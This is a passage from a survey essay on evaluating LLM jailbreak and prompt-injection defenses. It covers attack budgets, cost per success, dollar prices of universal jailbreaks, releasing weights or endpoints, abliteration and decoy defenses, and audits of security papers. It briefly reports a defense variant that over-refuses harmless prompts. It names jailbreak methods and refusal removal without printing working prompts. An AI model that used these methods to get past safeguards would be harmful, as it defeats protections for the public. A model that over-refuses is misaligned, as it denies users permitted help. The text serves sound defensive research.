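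Using AI to reproduce attacks also partly answers the objection that attack testing takes too many resources. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a team of AI agents that reads a paper about an attack and writes working code for it. The agents reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each. On average, the measured success rates were within 0.3 percentage points of the published ones, but this is because overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. A typical reproduction was off by about 6 points and the worst by 20.

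This makes it hard to excuse testing only one or two old attacks on the grounds that the others would take too long to implement. Papers still need an adaptive attack, because the agents reproduce published methods and don't redesign them for a new defense. Running the attacks also costs money. A search with 800 queries per case on the 80 AgentDojo cases that Nasr and colleagues used needs up to 64,000 queries for each pair of model and defense.

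### How success rates change with the budget

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 published jailbreaks by giving each the same number of calls to the target model, because a success rate depends on the number of attempts. It defines the success rate at budget B as the share of requests for which at least one of the first B responses is harmful.

Which attack succeeded more often depended on the call budget, B. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, an attack in which a language model explores a branching set of prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls, while Best-of-N, which tries random variations of a prompt, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. A designer who tested a defense only with Best-of-N and stopped after 5 calls would have made the defense look better than it was, even if they reported the results accurately.

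Simple attacks did surprisingly well. CodeAttack hides the request in computer code using eight fixed templates, which together succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests across five models. The only automated attack that did better, ReNeLLM, averaged 98.7% with just 3.9 calls to the target per request, but that count leaves out the many calls it made to its own rewriting model before sending anything to the target.

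For this reason, He and colleagues report calls to the attacker's model separately. They prefer to count calls rather than estimate total computation, because outsiders don't know how much computation a company's model uses. Calls to a commercial model are also scarce for a real attacker, since the company may limit them or suspend the account. That argument is weaker for a model with public weights, which an attacker can run privately as often as the hardware allows. Authors who defend such a model should also report computing time.

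Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, studied five attacks that spread a harmful request over a conversation. They first ran each with its original settings, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited every attack to 10 exchanges and three retries per turn, with no fresh starts. Finally, they kept the small budget and counted a success only if three automated judges agreed. These are the results on GPT-4o:

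| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo moved from fourth place to first. ActorBreaker lost more than half its successes under the small budget because it relies on switching to a new line of questions when one fails. The judge mattered even more for Foot-in-the-Door. Requiring authors to report their budget would therefore help little unless they also explain how they counted successes.

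Attackers can also put effort into trying different settings. Maple and colleagues propose a reporting duty, called distributional reporting, that includes a measure of how untypical the best setting is. The measure is the best success rate minus the mean, divided by the best. It is 0 if all settings work equally well. For bijection learning on Mistral-7B, it is (81 − 15.9) / 81, or about 0.80, so the best setting is far from typical.

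An author can raise this measure by adding settings that were never likely to work, which lower the mean without changing the threat. The share of requests on which any setting worked is more useful for judging a defense, as long as the paper also reports the number of attempts. With PAIR on Mistral-7B, the best of three prompt templates succeeded on 24% of requests after one round of rewording, while at least one of the three succeeded on 48%. More rounds raised both figures. Each extra template or round also adds effort, so readers need to see how many of each were used alongside the success rate.

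### Expected cost per success

The expected number of queries per success combines effort and success rate in a single number. If an attacker tries N requests, averages b queries on each, including those that fail, and succeeds on a share s of them, the attacker makes N × b queries and succeeds N × s times. The expected number of queries per success is therefore b / s.

Suppose an attack on an undefended model uses 5 queries per request on average and succeeds on 80% of requests. It needs 5 / 0.8 = 6.25 queries per success. Against the defended model, it uses 90 queries per request on average and succeeds on 30%, so it needs 90 / 0.3 = 300 queries per success. The defense has multiplied the number of queries per success by 300 / 6.25 = 48. Comparing only the success rates, 80% and 30%, would make the benefit look much smaller.

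*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to evaluate its own defense, which trains a model to look for signs of manipulation over a whole conversation. The defense reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 74.9% to 14.5%. The cost ratio ranged from 3.1 for one attack to 122 for another, ICON.

The figure of 122 is fragile because ICON succeeded on only 2 of the 120 test requests with the defense, compared with about 104 without it. With the same effort, a third success would have reduced the ratio to about 81, only one success would have doubled it to about 244, and no successes would have made it infinite. Authors who report such a ratio should give the number of successes behind it and a range of uncertainty.

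The ratio also depends on when the attacker gives up. ICON stops after six attempts, so it never records more than six per request, even if a determined attacker would have needed more. An average over requests may also be of little use to someone who wants one particular answer, which could be far easier or harder to get than the rest.

More seriously, Miah and colleagues ran the seven attacks as originally published. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew how TRACE reasons could write prompts to avoid the signs it looks for. Dividing effort by success makes the results of weak attacks easier to interpret, but the ratios still apply only to attackers who don't know how TRACE reasons.

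A designer can also make attacks expensive by having the model refuse too much. X-Teaming succeeded 0.8% of the time against one variant of TRACE, compared with 20.8% against the final version. But in one test that variant refused 36.7% of harmless prompts, while the final version refused 7.0%. A cost ratio without a measure of lost usefulness would have favored the variant, even though it was the worse product.

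### A price in dollars

Timm and colleagues express cost in dollars. They imagine an attacker who draws combinations of techniques at random and tries each on 8 requests. The attacker drops any combination that works on fewer than half of them and tests the rest on about 100 requests, stopping at the first that proves universal. The expected cost is roughly the price of a query, times the number of queries per combination, times the number of combinations the attacker must try. They raise the estimate when the successful combinations are very similar, because ten versions of one trick expose a model less than ten different tricks do.

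In July 2026, using random search to find a universal jailbreak for at least one area cost an estimated $58 or so for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For particular areas, the estimates ranged from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini, except in biology, where the search found no universal jailbreak for either model. The search found none in any area for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

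Where the search found no successful attack, the leaderboard shows "more than $14,200". Statisticians call such a value censored, because the true value lies beyond the point where measurement stopped. The calculation uses the rule of thumb that, after n independent trials with no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A price based on that rate is the lowest that fits the results.

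The $14,200 figure is the same for all four models, so it can't show which are harder to break. It also applies only to the imagined attacker, who picks at random from a fixed list. Timm and colleagues excluded every method that adjusts an attack to the target's responses, even though they consider such methods especially effective against the strongest models. An adaptive attacker might spend much less to find a jailbreak, or much more without finding one.

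The prices for the weaker models depend heavily on the assumed procedure. Without the quick test on 8 requests, Grok's median price across the five areas rises from $164 to $925, and Gemini's from $393 to about $3,300. The estimated price falls if the attacker demands a more reliable jailbreak, because the confirming test then needs fewer requests. The order of the models stayed the same under every assumption the researchers tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts. The prices also leave out the cost of building the attack software.

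The leaderboard comes with a proposed minimum standard for companies. A model's safeguards should stop every known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails lacks protections competitors already use, but that one that passes may still be insecure.

Researchers who propose defenses could use a standard like this as a low-effort first test, though it would have the same limits as AutoAttack. FAR.AI plans to revise the list as new attacks appear. The revisions would make it harder to build a defense around the list, but also harder to compare results from different years.

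### Whether to limit the attacker

Nasr and colleagues ask only whether a defense works. They accept that some systems, such as good encryption, are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has. But they don't consider a defense secure in that sense if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. They think limiting the attacker mostly hides weaknesses that a real attacker would find.

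He et al. start from the opposite premise, that real attackers do face limits, and argue that it is unfair to compare attacks that made different numbers of attempts. Timm et al. add a practical reason to measure cost. If some commercial models are over a hundred times as expensive to break as others, a malicious user will probably choose the cheapest, and the public should know which one that is.

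In practice, the two sides are closer than they sound, because no experiment can give an attacker unlimited resources. The search by Nasr and colleagues stopped at 800 queries, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Researchers still have to choose whether to treat the budget as generous enough to ignore or as part of the result.

The attack budget should depend on what the authors claim. If they claim that a defense is robust, they should attack it until more effort stops helping, and a single success within the threat model counts against the claim, whatever it cost. The same applies when one success is enough to do great harm or when others can reuse it. A universal jailbreak that costs $278 to find costs about 28 cents per person if a thousand people use it, and someone seeking help with a biological weapon might pay many times $14,200.

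Cost is the better measure when authors claim only to make attacks slower or more expensive. For example, it suits a filter against spam-like prompt injections, where each success earns the attacker little and each attempt risks a suspended account. If a successful injection earns $5 on average but getting it past the filter costs $20, most attackers will give up even though the filter can be broken. The authors would need to show that the attack is still expensive for someone who knows how the filter works, and that one success doesn't make the next one cheap.

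Authors don't need to settle the argument before they publish. An attack that runs for up to 100 queries per request also produces the success rate at every smaller budget, so authors can plot the whole curve without running more queries. Readers can then find the success rate for the attackers they care about, from casual ones who try a few queries to determined ones who try many. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the authors stopped too early to claim that the defense is robust.

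## Giving others the weights, code or an endpoint to attack

Outsiders have less reason than the authors to go easy on a defense, but they need access to it. The attacks they can test depend on whether the authors provide the model's weights, its code or only a way to send it prompts.

### What each form of access permits

Authors provide the most access by releasing the defended model's weights, along with any filters and prompts that belong to the defense. Outsiders can then compute gradients, read the model's internal activity and retrain or edit the model. Some claims can't be tested by sending prompts to the released model, because the attacker has to alter it. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions once someone has removed their refusals. The removal method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity behind refusals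 and deletes it from the weights, which takes minutes on consumer hardware. After this attack, 51% to 90% of answers from seven of the eight models contained a serious error.

Carlini and colleagues ask for the full code as well, with a one-line script that runs the whole defense on a given input. Designers usually write code to evaluate many inputs efficiently, but an outsider first needs a simple, correct way to run one. The code may contain the whole defense if that defense is a prompt, but if it is safety training, outsiders with only the code must first train their own copy of the model.

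An endpoint lets programs send inputs to a model that someone else runs. A public demonstration is usually a web page where people type prompts by hand.

| Access | What outsiders can do | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights | Use gradients, internal activity, edits and unlimited queries | Nothing, if the release includes every part of the defense |
| Full code, no trained weights | Read the design, find mistakes, rebuild the defense | Attacks on the exact model, if the defense involves training |
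| Gated weights | The same as with released weights, after approval | Attacks by people who don't get approval |
| Query endpoint | Automated search, reinforcement learning and manual attempts, within query limits | Gradient attacks and edits to the weights |
| Public demonstration | Manual attempts | Usually large automated searches as well |

An endpoint is better for refuting a claim than for supporting it. Nasr and colleagues got past Google's Model Armor filter even though Google does not release it. When attacks through an endpoint fail, the reason is less clear. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on GPT-5.5 through a service that rejected blatantly harmful prompts before they reached the model. They counted those rejections as failed attacks and warned that the results understate what an unfiltered model would allow. The test is therefore a fair measure of the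 whole service, but not of the model's safety training.

### Why outsiders need the exact model

Conference papers are too short to specify every detail of a defense, so Carlini and colleagues treat the code as the definitive description. They also want authors to release the same model they evaluated, since results from a different one may not be comparable. Attacks on the weights especially depend on having that model. Russinovich describes a defense that plants a decoy signal so that abliteration deletes the wrong thing. Attackers who recalculated the target from the defended model brought their success rate back up to 65%.

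Without the original model, outsiders have to rebuild it. In the 2018 study of image defenses, rebuilding took five times as long as testing. If an attack on the rebuilt model succeeds, the designers can also say that the copy was faulty.

AI agents like those built by Fang and colleagues have probably made rewriting code easier since then, though they rebuilt attacks rather than trained defenses. Retraining still takes computing power, but the result can be close to the original. When Yu and colleagues trained the same defense three times from different random starting points, one attack success rate was 6.2%, 6.8% and 7.6%. A careful copy would have been good enough to test their main claim.

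Releasing a defense has led to quick corrections, as with Circuit Breakers and the 2024 image defense that Carlini broke by changing one line of code. Cygnet shows what can happen without a release. The human red-teaming study by Li and colleagues used the designers' own figure of 0% for automated attacks. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reprints a review of what appears to be the same study. The reviewer asked why the researchers could not test Cygnet in its original setup, given that the Llama model was open and the defense had a published paper. But an open base model and a paper do not give outsiders the defended weights.

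The same gap can appear in papers that use only public materials. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a November paper on detecting jailbreaks, links to a repository that did not yet contain the code. The paper notes that its models, datasets and benchmarks are public, but these do not include the trained detector, which is the part an attacker has to fool.

### What could go wrong with release

The risk depends on what the authors release. Releasing a defended version of a public model adds little danger, because anyone can already download the undefended one. Releasing the weights of a powerful new model is much riskier and cannot be undone. According to Russinovich, essentially every popular open model has versions without refusals within days of its release. A company may also be unable to publish a commercial system without giving away its product.

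Attack tools pose a different problem. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could help people misuse known jailbreaks by making them easier to run at scale. Nasr and colleagues respond to the same objection to their own attacks by arguing that staying silent would be more dangerous, because people would keep deploying defenses that only appear to work. This is a strong reason to publish the finding and the method, but a weaker one to publish a trained attacker or thousands of working prompts, because readers don't need either to learn that a defense fails.

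Withholding the models' answers also prevents outsiders from checking whether the judge scored them correctly. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) kept harmful outputs private and reported its findings to companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *DoubtProbe* (2026) describes a compromise, a repository that includes the outputs but redacts harmful replies where necessary.

Sometimes releasing material that would make a test more informative would also defeat the defense. For example, outside testers would want the undefended model for comparison, but Russinovich's defense assumes that no such version is public, because an attacker with both models could compare them and undo the training.

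### The safeguards item in the NeurIPS checklist

In the eleventh item of the mandatory NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and briefly justify their answer. The guidance, which Yu and colleagues reprint with their answers, gives usage rules, access restrictions and safety filters as examples. NeurIPS acknowledges there that safeguards are difficult to provide but asks authors to make a good-faith effort.

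The item requires authors to report their safeguards but does not set a standard for how strong those safeguards must be. It also covers only the dangers of release, while other rules address what readers lose when authors withhold something. Under the checklist's guidance on reproducibility, authors may limit access to a closed model, but other researchers should have some way to reproduce or verify the results. The ethics code in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook calls for controlled use of high-risk models and also for enough access to allow "external scrutiny and auditing". Authors can meet both requests by giving access to qualified outsiders, but not by withholding everything.

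### A defense released without its attacker

Yu and colleagues had to make this choice in November 2026. Their method trains two language models in turn. The attacker rewrites harmful requests and gets extra reward for covering a grid of 120 combinations of topic and style. The defender learns to refuse the new attacks and some older ones. On one set of adversarial prompts, this reduced the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 70.1% to 6.8%.

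They released the defender's weights, training code, evaluation tools and an archive of successful attacks with the operational details removed. They withheld the attacker's weights, and anyone who wants the full archive must sign an agreement not to misuse it.

Outsiders can still test the main claim, that the defender resists attacks, because they have the defender and can bring their own attackers. The trained attacker succeeded on 5.33% of 600 requests against its own defender, compared with 10.33% for the same attacker before any training. Yu and colleagues take the low figure as evidence of a strong defender, but the defender was trained against that particular attacker and may have learned to resist only its kinds of attack. An outsider could run a harder test by holding the defender fixed and training a new attacker against it, which would need nothing that the team withheld.

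The claims about the attacker are much harder to check. After training, the attacker succeeded on an average of 67.7% of requests against four models it had not trained with, up from 33.5% before. To verify this, outsiders would have to train their own attacker. The team used a single machine with eight A100 processors, which many laboratories could obtain. But the paper calls the released code "training code" in one place and "defender training code" in another, so it is unclear whether the release includes the code for training the attacker. With the edited archive, outsiders can check how much of the grid the attacks cover, but not whether the original prompts work.

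Releasing the attacker would have given anyone a tool that roughly doubled the success of an automated search called AutoDAN-Turbo against two commercial models. With the withheld attacker, the search succeeded on 15.0% of requests against Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.9% against GPT-5.5, compared with 6.9% and 10.0% with the untrained version. Someone with skill and a similar machine might be able to rebuild the attacker from the paper, so withholding the weights probably delays misuse more than it prevents it. But withholding them was sensible, because the claim about the defense could still be fully tested.

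### Review-only and gated access

Authors who cannot release something publicly may be able to show it to reviewers. NeurIPS reviewers must keep submitted code confidential and use it only for the review. The supplementary file can be at most 100 MB, while a model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per weight, so authors would have to host it elsewhere, much as NeurIPS lets them share large datasets through an anonymous link. Reviewers also have only four weeks, according to the guidelines that NeurIPS (2026) issued for its evaluations and datasets track, which follows the main track's timetable. That may be enough time to find a mistake in the code, but anyone who thinks of a better attack later would not have access.

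*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more thorough form of confidential review. Authors would release their materials publicly unless doing so created a serious risk. In that case, a panel of five to seven people without ties to the company would examine the materials in a secure environment and publish a short statement on whether they support the claim. If this were also impossible, the authors could mention the result as context, but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

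The panel would handle at most five papers in its first round, and its members would together spend 40 to 60 hours on each. Human red-teaming by Li and colleagues took up to 360 hours. The panel could therefore check the prompts, scoring and judge, but would have little time to attack the model. The proposal also mainly covers very large models and tests of dangerous capabilities, so it would exclude many academic defenses built on small models.

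Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that such rules would drive companies away from peer review. They reply that if a company cannot show its evidence even in confidence, readers learn something about the claim. They also accept that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the companies under review, so panel members would have to recuse themselves from papers by recent collaborators.

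Gated sharing is the best of these compromises for testing a defense, because approved outsiders can run any attack and have time to develop new ones. However, designers who approve each request themselves could turn away their most capable critics. NeurIPS's *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ* allows restricted access to a dataset only if the public good requires it and an established approval procedure is open to a large section of the public. The same conditions would work well for weights if the access agreement also lets outsiders publish successful attacks.

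### Endpoints that change or close

A temporary endpoint lets outsiders test a claim about black-box attackers, but only while it is open. This limit is serious because good attacks often come late. Nasr and colleagues published their attacks in October 2025, and several of the defenses they broke dated from 2024. If those defenses had been available only through endpoints that closed after a few months, their original results might still be unchallenged.

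An endpoint that stays open can change without notice. If attackers record the version and date, a successful attack is still evidence that that version was vulnerable. But a claim of robustness also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, and testing those requires the same version to remain available. Authors who can offer only an endpoint should therefore limit their claim to a named version, a testing period and a stated budget. Vishwarupe and colleagues would similarly require authors to specify which version of the model they tested and which other components were running.

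Public code does not solve this problem if the defense relies on a company's model. *DoubtProbe* comes with its full source code, but anyone who reruns the tests needs their own access to the model. If the company retires that model, the code may run with a newer one, but the results will describe a different system. A company that cannot publish its model could leave a frozen copy with a trusted host, such as the national AI safety institutes that Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest for confidential review. Researchers could then test new attacks on the version described in the paper, even years later.

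## What audits of published papers and peer reviews show

The standards described so far come mostly from researchers who think current practice is poor. Measuring how poor it is requires selecting published papers by a fixed rule and checking each one. Researchers have done this for language-model security papers in general, for jailbreak benchmarks and for defenses against tampered training. Nobody appears to have done it to find what share of language-model defense papers include an adaptive attack.

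### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) audited papers from four leading security conferences and four software-engineering conferences. It started with more than 1,000 candidates from 2023 and 2024 and kept all 72 in which a language model was essential to the work. About half of these study the security or safety of the models themselves. The rest use models for other security tasks, such as finding software bugs.

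Fifteen researchers checked the papers for nine pitfalls. Each paper had two independent readers, who then discussed their differences, and a larger group settled 25 of the 648 judgments. Agreement between readers averaged 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, which means many judgments were not obvious.

Every paper had at least one pitfall that affected all or part of its work. Authors discussed only 15.71% of the pitfalls the readers found. Five of the nine types of pitfall are directly relevant to safety defenses. The counts below include cases the readers thought likely but could not confirm.

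| Pitfall | Papers affected, of 72 | Papers that discussed it | How it could mislead readers of a defense paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not identifying the exact model version | 62 | 0 | Outsiders may attack a different model |
| Test data leaking into training | 47 | 10 | The defense may have seen the test attacks |
| Generalizing from one model to others | 34 | 5 | A defense that works on a small model may fail on a large one |
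| Relying on one fixed or vague prompt | 23 | 5 | Different wording may change the result |
| Using a model's labels without checking them | 15 | 9 | The judge may miscount successful attacks |

Every paper had a pitfall, but that doesn't necessarily make its results wrong. Missing version details alone affected 62 papers, and a result can be correct without those details. Authors who use commercial models also can't find out exactly what those models were trained on. But authors rarely discussed their pitfalls, which is harder to excuse because they can admit a problem they can't fix. Excluding missing version details, which no author discussed, would raise the rate of discussion only to about a fifth.

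Attack success rates can vary greatly with the exact version of the model tested. Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key to protect and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key 4.63% of the time and the next version 16.11%. A designer who tested the second version without a defense and the first version with one could report a 71% reduction in successful attacks even if the defense did nothing. Compressing a model's weights to save memory also changed the results. Attacks on one copy of Llama 2 7B succeeded 11.22% of the time at full precision and 29.59% at four bits per weight.

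The nine pitfalls don't include failing to use adaptive attacks, so a paper could avoid all nine and still test its defense only with old prompts. The audit also leaves out NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where many papers on safety training appear.

### Benchmarks that report only a success rate

In *SoK*, a survey whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys of jailbreaks. By their count, 20 of the 28 judged attacks by success rate alone, without measuring how consistently an attack succeeds over repeated runs, whether it also works on other models, or how much computation it takes. Only 5 measured whether a defense preserved the model's ordinary performance, which several of the proposed standards ask authors to report.

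The figure of 20 reflects how researchers summarized their attacks, not how many of the attacks were weak. The 28 works are not papers proposing defenses. Researchers can design an attack for one particular defense and report only its success rate, or run a static test set and also report consistency, transfer to other models and cost. Xu and colleagues propose a fuller set of metrics, but none of these metrics records whether the attacker knew about the defense.

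Their survey is more encouraging about access to code. Of the 20 published jailbreak defenses it lists, 16 have open-source code. The list includes only selected representative methods, so it can't be used to estimate how common open-source code is across the field.

### Counting adaptive attacks

The closest substitute for the missing count covers defenses against backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model during training and later triggers with a particular input. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses, nearly all from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. The papers considered an adaptive attacker for about 58% of the defenses, with roughly 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences.

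These figures may not carry over to language models, because most of the defenses protect image classifiers. The 58% may also be too high. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers almost never test backdoor defenses against attackers who know how the defense works. That is hard to reconcile with a majority of papers considering adaptive attackers. Perhaps many papers adapted an attack without giving the attacker full knowledge of the defense. Abad and colleagues have released their data, so others could check this and break the figure down by year.

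Even by the generous count, about four in ten of the backdoor defense papers accepted at these peer-reviewed conferences considered no adaptive attacker. Individual reviewers may have wanted an adaptive attack, but the conferences as a group did not require one for acceptance.

For language models, the evidence is experts' impressions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most security evaluations of agents use a fixed attack strategy, and calls this the "oblivious adversary assumption". *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that researchers test most prompt-injection defenses for agents on the fixed attack texts that come with benchmarks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes many academic evaluations as non-adaptive. Nasr and colleagues judge defenses in general similarly.

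These groups agree, so non-adaptive testing is probably common. But none gives a count, and all except the survey present their own adaptive attacks, so they have a reason to stress the gap. *AutoDojo*, for example, introduces an automated attack that got past four of the five defenses that had stopped almost all fixed attacks on one agent.

An accurate count of defense papers that test adaptive attacks would take more than searching abstracts for the word "adaptive". *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reviews seven defenses that control an agent's actions from outside the model. Its abstract says all seven were tested only on static benchmarks, but the paper later acknowledges that Progent's designers reported adaptive attacks on their own system in an appendix, and that CaMeL's designers demonstrated ways to leak information from theirs.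 Since a review of only seven systems contains this inconsistency, an audit of a hundred papers would need written coding rules and at least two readers for each paper.

Such an audit would also need to record more than a yes or no for each paper, including the attacker's knowledge and effort and the result on the undefended model. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gathered 41 papers on prompt-injection defenses through a documented search, and these would be a reasonable starting point. Recording each paper's date would show whether practice changed after Nasr and colleagues published their re-attack study in October 2025.

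An audit that checks only whether attacks were adaptive would miss some serious flaws. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines what text a guardrail is allowed to read while researchers score it. With the same attack, prompts, defense and judge, the guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in three of four test conditions or in none, depending on which text filled one internal slot.

### Four papers from 2026

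A few recent papers show how much detail a yes-or-no count would leave out. They are not a representative sample, and three of them deal with the same threat, abliteration.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) presents the decoy defense mentioned in the previous section. Attackers normally find the pattern behind a model's refusals by comparing its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The decoy signal is strongest on harmful requests, so it shows up in that comparison. On Llama 3 8B, the defense cut the success rate of standard abliteration from 85% to 1.8%.

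The 65% success rate comes from the designers' own test of an attacker who knew about the decoys. After each deletion, this attacker measured the pattern again and deleted whatever new pattern appeared. The best training-based defense did only slightly better, at 58%. Muhamed and colleagues reported both figures in the abstract.

They leave attackers who retrain the model out of their threat model, arguing that most people who strip safeguards use ready-made editing tools. That is reasonable for a paper whose title claims only a defense against abliteration. But earlier research found that retraining on a few harmful examples can undo safety training, so the 65% figure understates what a determined person could do with the released model.

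*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) proposes a similar defense, which plants a misleading signal in one layer of the model and removes it in the next. The paper tests the defense with Heretic, a public tool that tries 200 edits to find the one that leaves the fewest refusals without changing the model's ordinary behavior much. Across four models, the defense raised the average refusal rate after the most damaging edit from 16.25% to 71.75%.

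An auditor would have trouble deciding whether this attack was adaptive. Heretic searched for new edits against each defended model, but it always measured the refusal pattern by its default method, which the defense was built to confuse. According to the limitations section, other ways of measuring the pattern remain untested. The jump from 1.8% to 65% against the earlier decoy defense suggests that an attacker who changed the measurement could do much better here too, but the two defenses work differently enough that this is only a guess.

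*Bait-and-Recover* also does not compare its defense with earlier ones such as Circuit Breakers, because researchers had tested those against other kinds of attack. The paper therefore shows that its defense is better than no defense against one tool, but not whether it is better than the earlier ones. Running Heretic on models with the earlier defenses would have answered that question without a new attack.

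*Fool's Gold* is unusual because Russinovich set its rules before taking the measurements they governed. An attack first had to remove the model's refusals and produce real harmful answers. If an attack failed, the rules required a search for a stronger one and did not count the failure in the defense's favor.

The rules also set a pass mark, which required at least 40% of the attacked model's answers to dangerous questions to contain a serious error. One of the eight models, Qwen3.5-9B, reached only 20.2%, and Russinovich reported this result as a failure. The rules were set in advance but could still be changed through dated amendments, which made any changes visible.

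The pass mark applied only to single answers, however. An attacker can also ask the same question 64 times and combine the most common value for each step. Tested on 24 questions per model, this attack produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of questions on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B, although both models had passed. Russinovich reports these figures and limits the claim for Qwen3.5-27B to single answers. Setting rules in advance stops an author from choosing a pass mark to fit the results, but it doesn't ensure that the pass mark covers the strongest attack.

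*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) handles limited resources well. It studies combinations of defenses using only attackers who know the defense they face. One defense could not be attacked this way within the budget, and the paper reports this. Other papers could do the same, since reporting "not tested" takes no extra work and is more useful than reporting a low success rate from an unsuitable attack.

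### What reviewers ask for

None of these audits covered peer reviews, so they cannot show how often reviewers asked for adaptive attacks or whether the requests affected decisions. Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that defenses already face a stricter standard than attacks. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one model under favorable conditions, while a defense has to work across many models and attackers without making the model less useful.

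Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers among those cited in 16 surveys of AI security. Papers from security conferences and journals were about twice as likely to present attacks as defenses. At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, defenses slightly outnumbered attacks.

Security conferences also had the higher rate of adaptive testing in the backdoor audit. Both patterns could arise because security reviewers demand more from defenses and reject more of them, or because security researchers prefer writing attack papers and already know how to test defenses properly. Neither count includes rejected submissions, so neither can distinguish between these explanations.

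Individual cases are mixed. The reviewer who asked about Cygnet's original setup wanted a more realistic test, but the reviewers of the two image defenses either missed the impossible results or let them pass.

Better evidence could come from OpenReview, a website where ICLR and some other conferences publish reviews, authors' replies and decisions. Only the reviews can show whether anyone asked for a stronger adaptive attack on a defense that later failed, such as Circuit Breakers. Reading only the reviews of broken defenses would invite hindsight bias, because any doubt a reviewer raised would seem justified in retrospect. A fair study would also include defenses that have held up and rejected papers.

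Such a study should also follow each request through to the decision. If a reviewer asks for an adaptive attack and the authors add one during the discussion period, the request has changed the paper even if the scores stay the same. But authors may have only days to reply, so the added attack could be too weak to test the defense properly.

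## What conferences require of authors and reviewers

Reviewers can ask for an adaptive attack even if no rule mentions one. But with a written rule, authors know what is expected before they submit, and every reviewer has the same grounds for objecting. Conferences publish such rules in calls for papers, author checklists and reviewer guides. Recent calls from five security conferences and two recent NeurIPS reviewer guides don't mention adaptive attacks. Two of the conferences require a threat model for papers on the security of machine learning, and several of the rules on sharing artifacts are strict.

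### Threat models

USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, accepts papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2025) for the 2026 conference requires these papers to describe the attacker, the parts of the system open to attack, and how general and practical the attack is. USENIX repeats this rule for 2027 almost word for word.

The rule does not mention what the attacker knows, which Carlini and colleagues made a basic part of a threat model in 2019. Authors could describe an attacker who does not know about their defense, test the defense with old prompts, and still comply. The requirement that attacks be practical could also discourage strong tests, because few real attackers have white-box access to a commercial model. Authors can avoid this conflict by stating which attackers they expect and explaining that they used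 a stronger one to look for weaknesses.

This rule is a reporting requirement. USENIX tells authors to read its machine-learning page to avoid desk rejection (rejection by the organizers without review), but the page mentions desk rejection only for papers outside the conference's scope.

The ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) goes further in its 2026 *Call for Papers*, which requires authors in the machine-learning security track to provide a threat model with the same four parts or explain why their paper doesn't need one. The evaluation must also be "linked to the threat model".

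Of these rules, the CCS rule comes closest to requiring adaptive attacks. If authors claim that their filter stops attackers who have read the paper, a test using only older prompts doesn't match the claim, and a reviewer could cite the rule. Authors could still comply by claiming only that the filter stops people who don't know about it. That result would be weaker, but its limits would be clear to readers.

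CCS also excludes papers that present "trial-and-error probes" or collections of examples. The organizers probably meant attack papers that only list successful jailbreaks. Researchers who break a defense by hand should therefore describe their method, including how long they spent and what they knew.

Three other security conferences have no threat-model rule in their calls: the *48th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy* (IEEE S&P 2027), the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS 2027), and the *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (SaTML 2025).

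### Whether the image-era norm was ever a written rule

SaTML's first call for papers, *IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, invited papers on defenses without saying how authors should test them. In 2025, SaTML listed only general criteria, such as novelty and quality of execution. SaTML is the most likely place to find the norm from image research in writing, because it specializes in the security of machine learning and first met in 2023, several years after the main guidance on adaptive attacks appeared.

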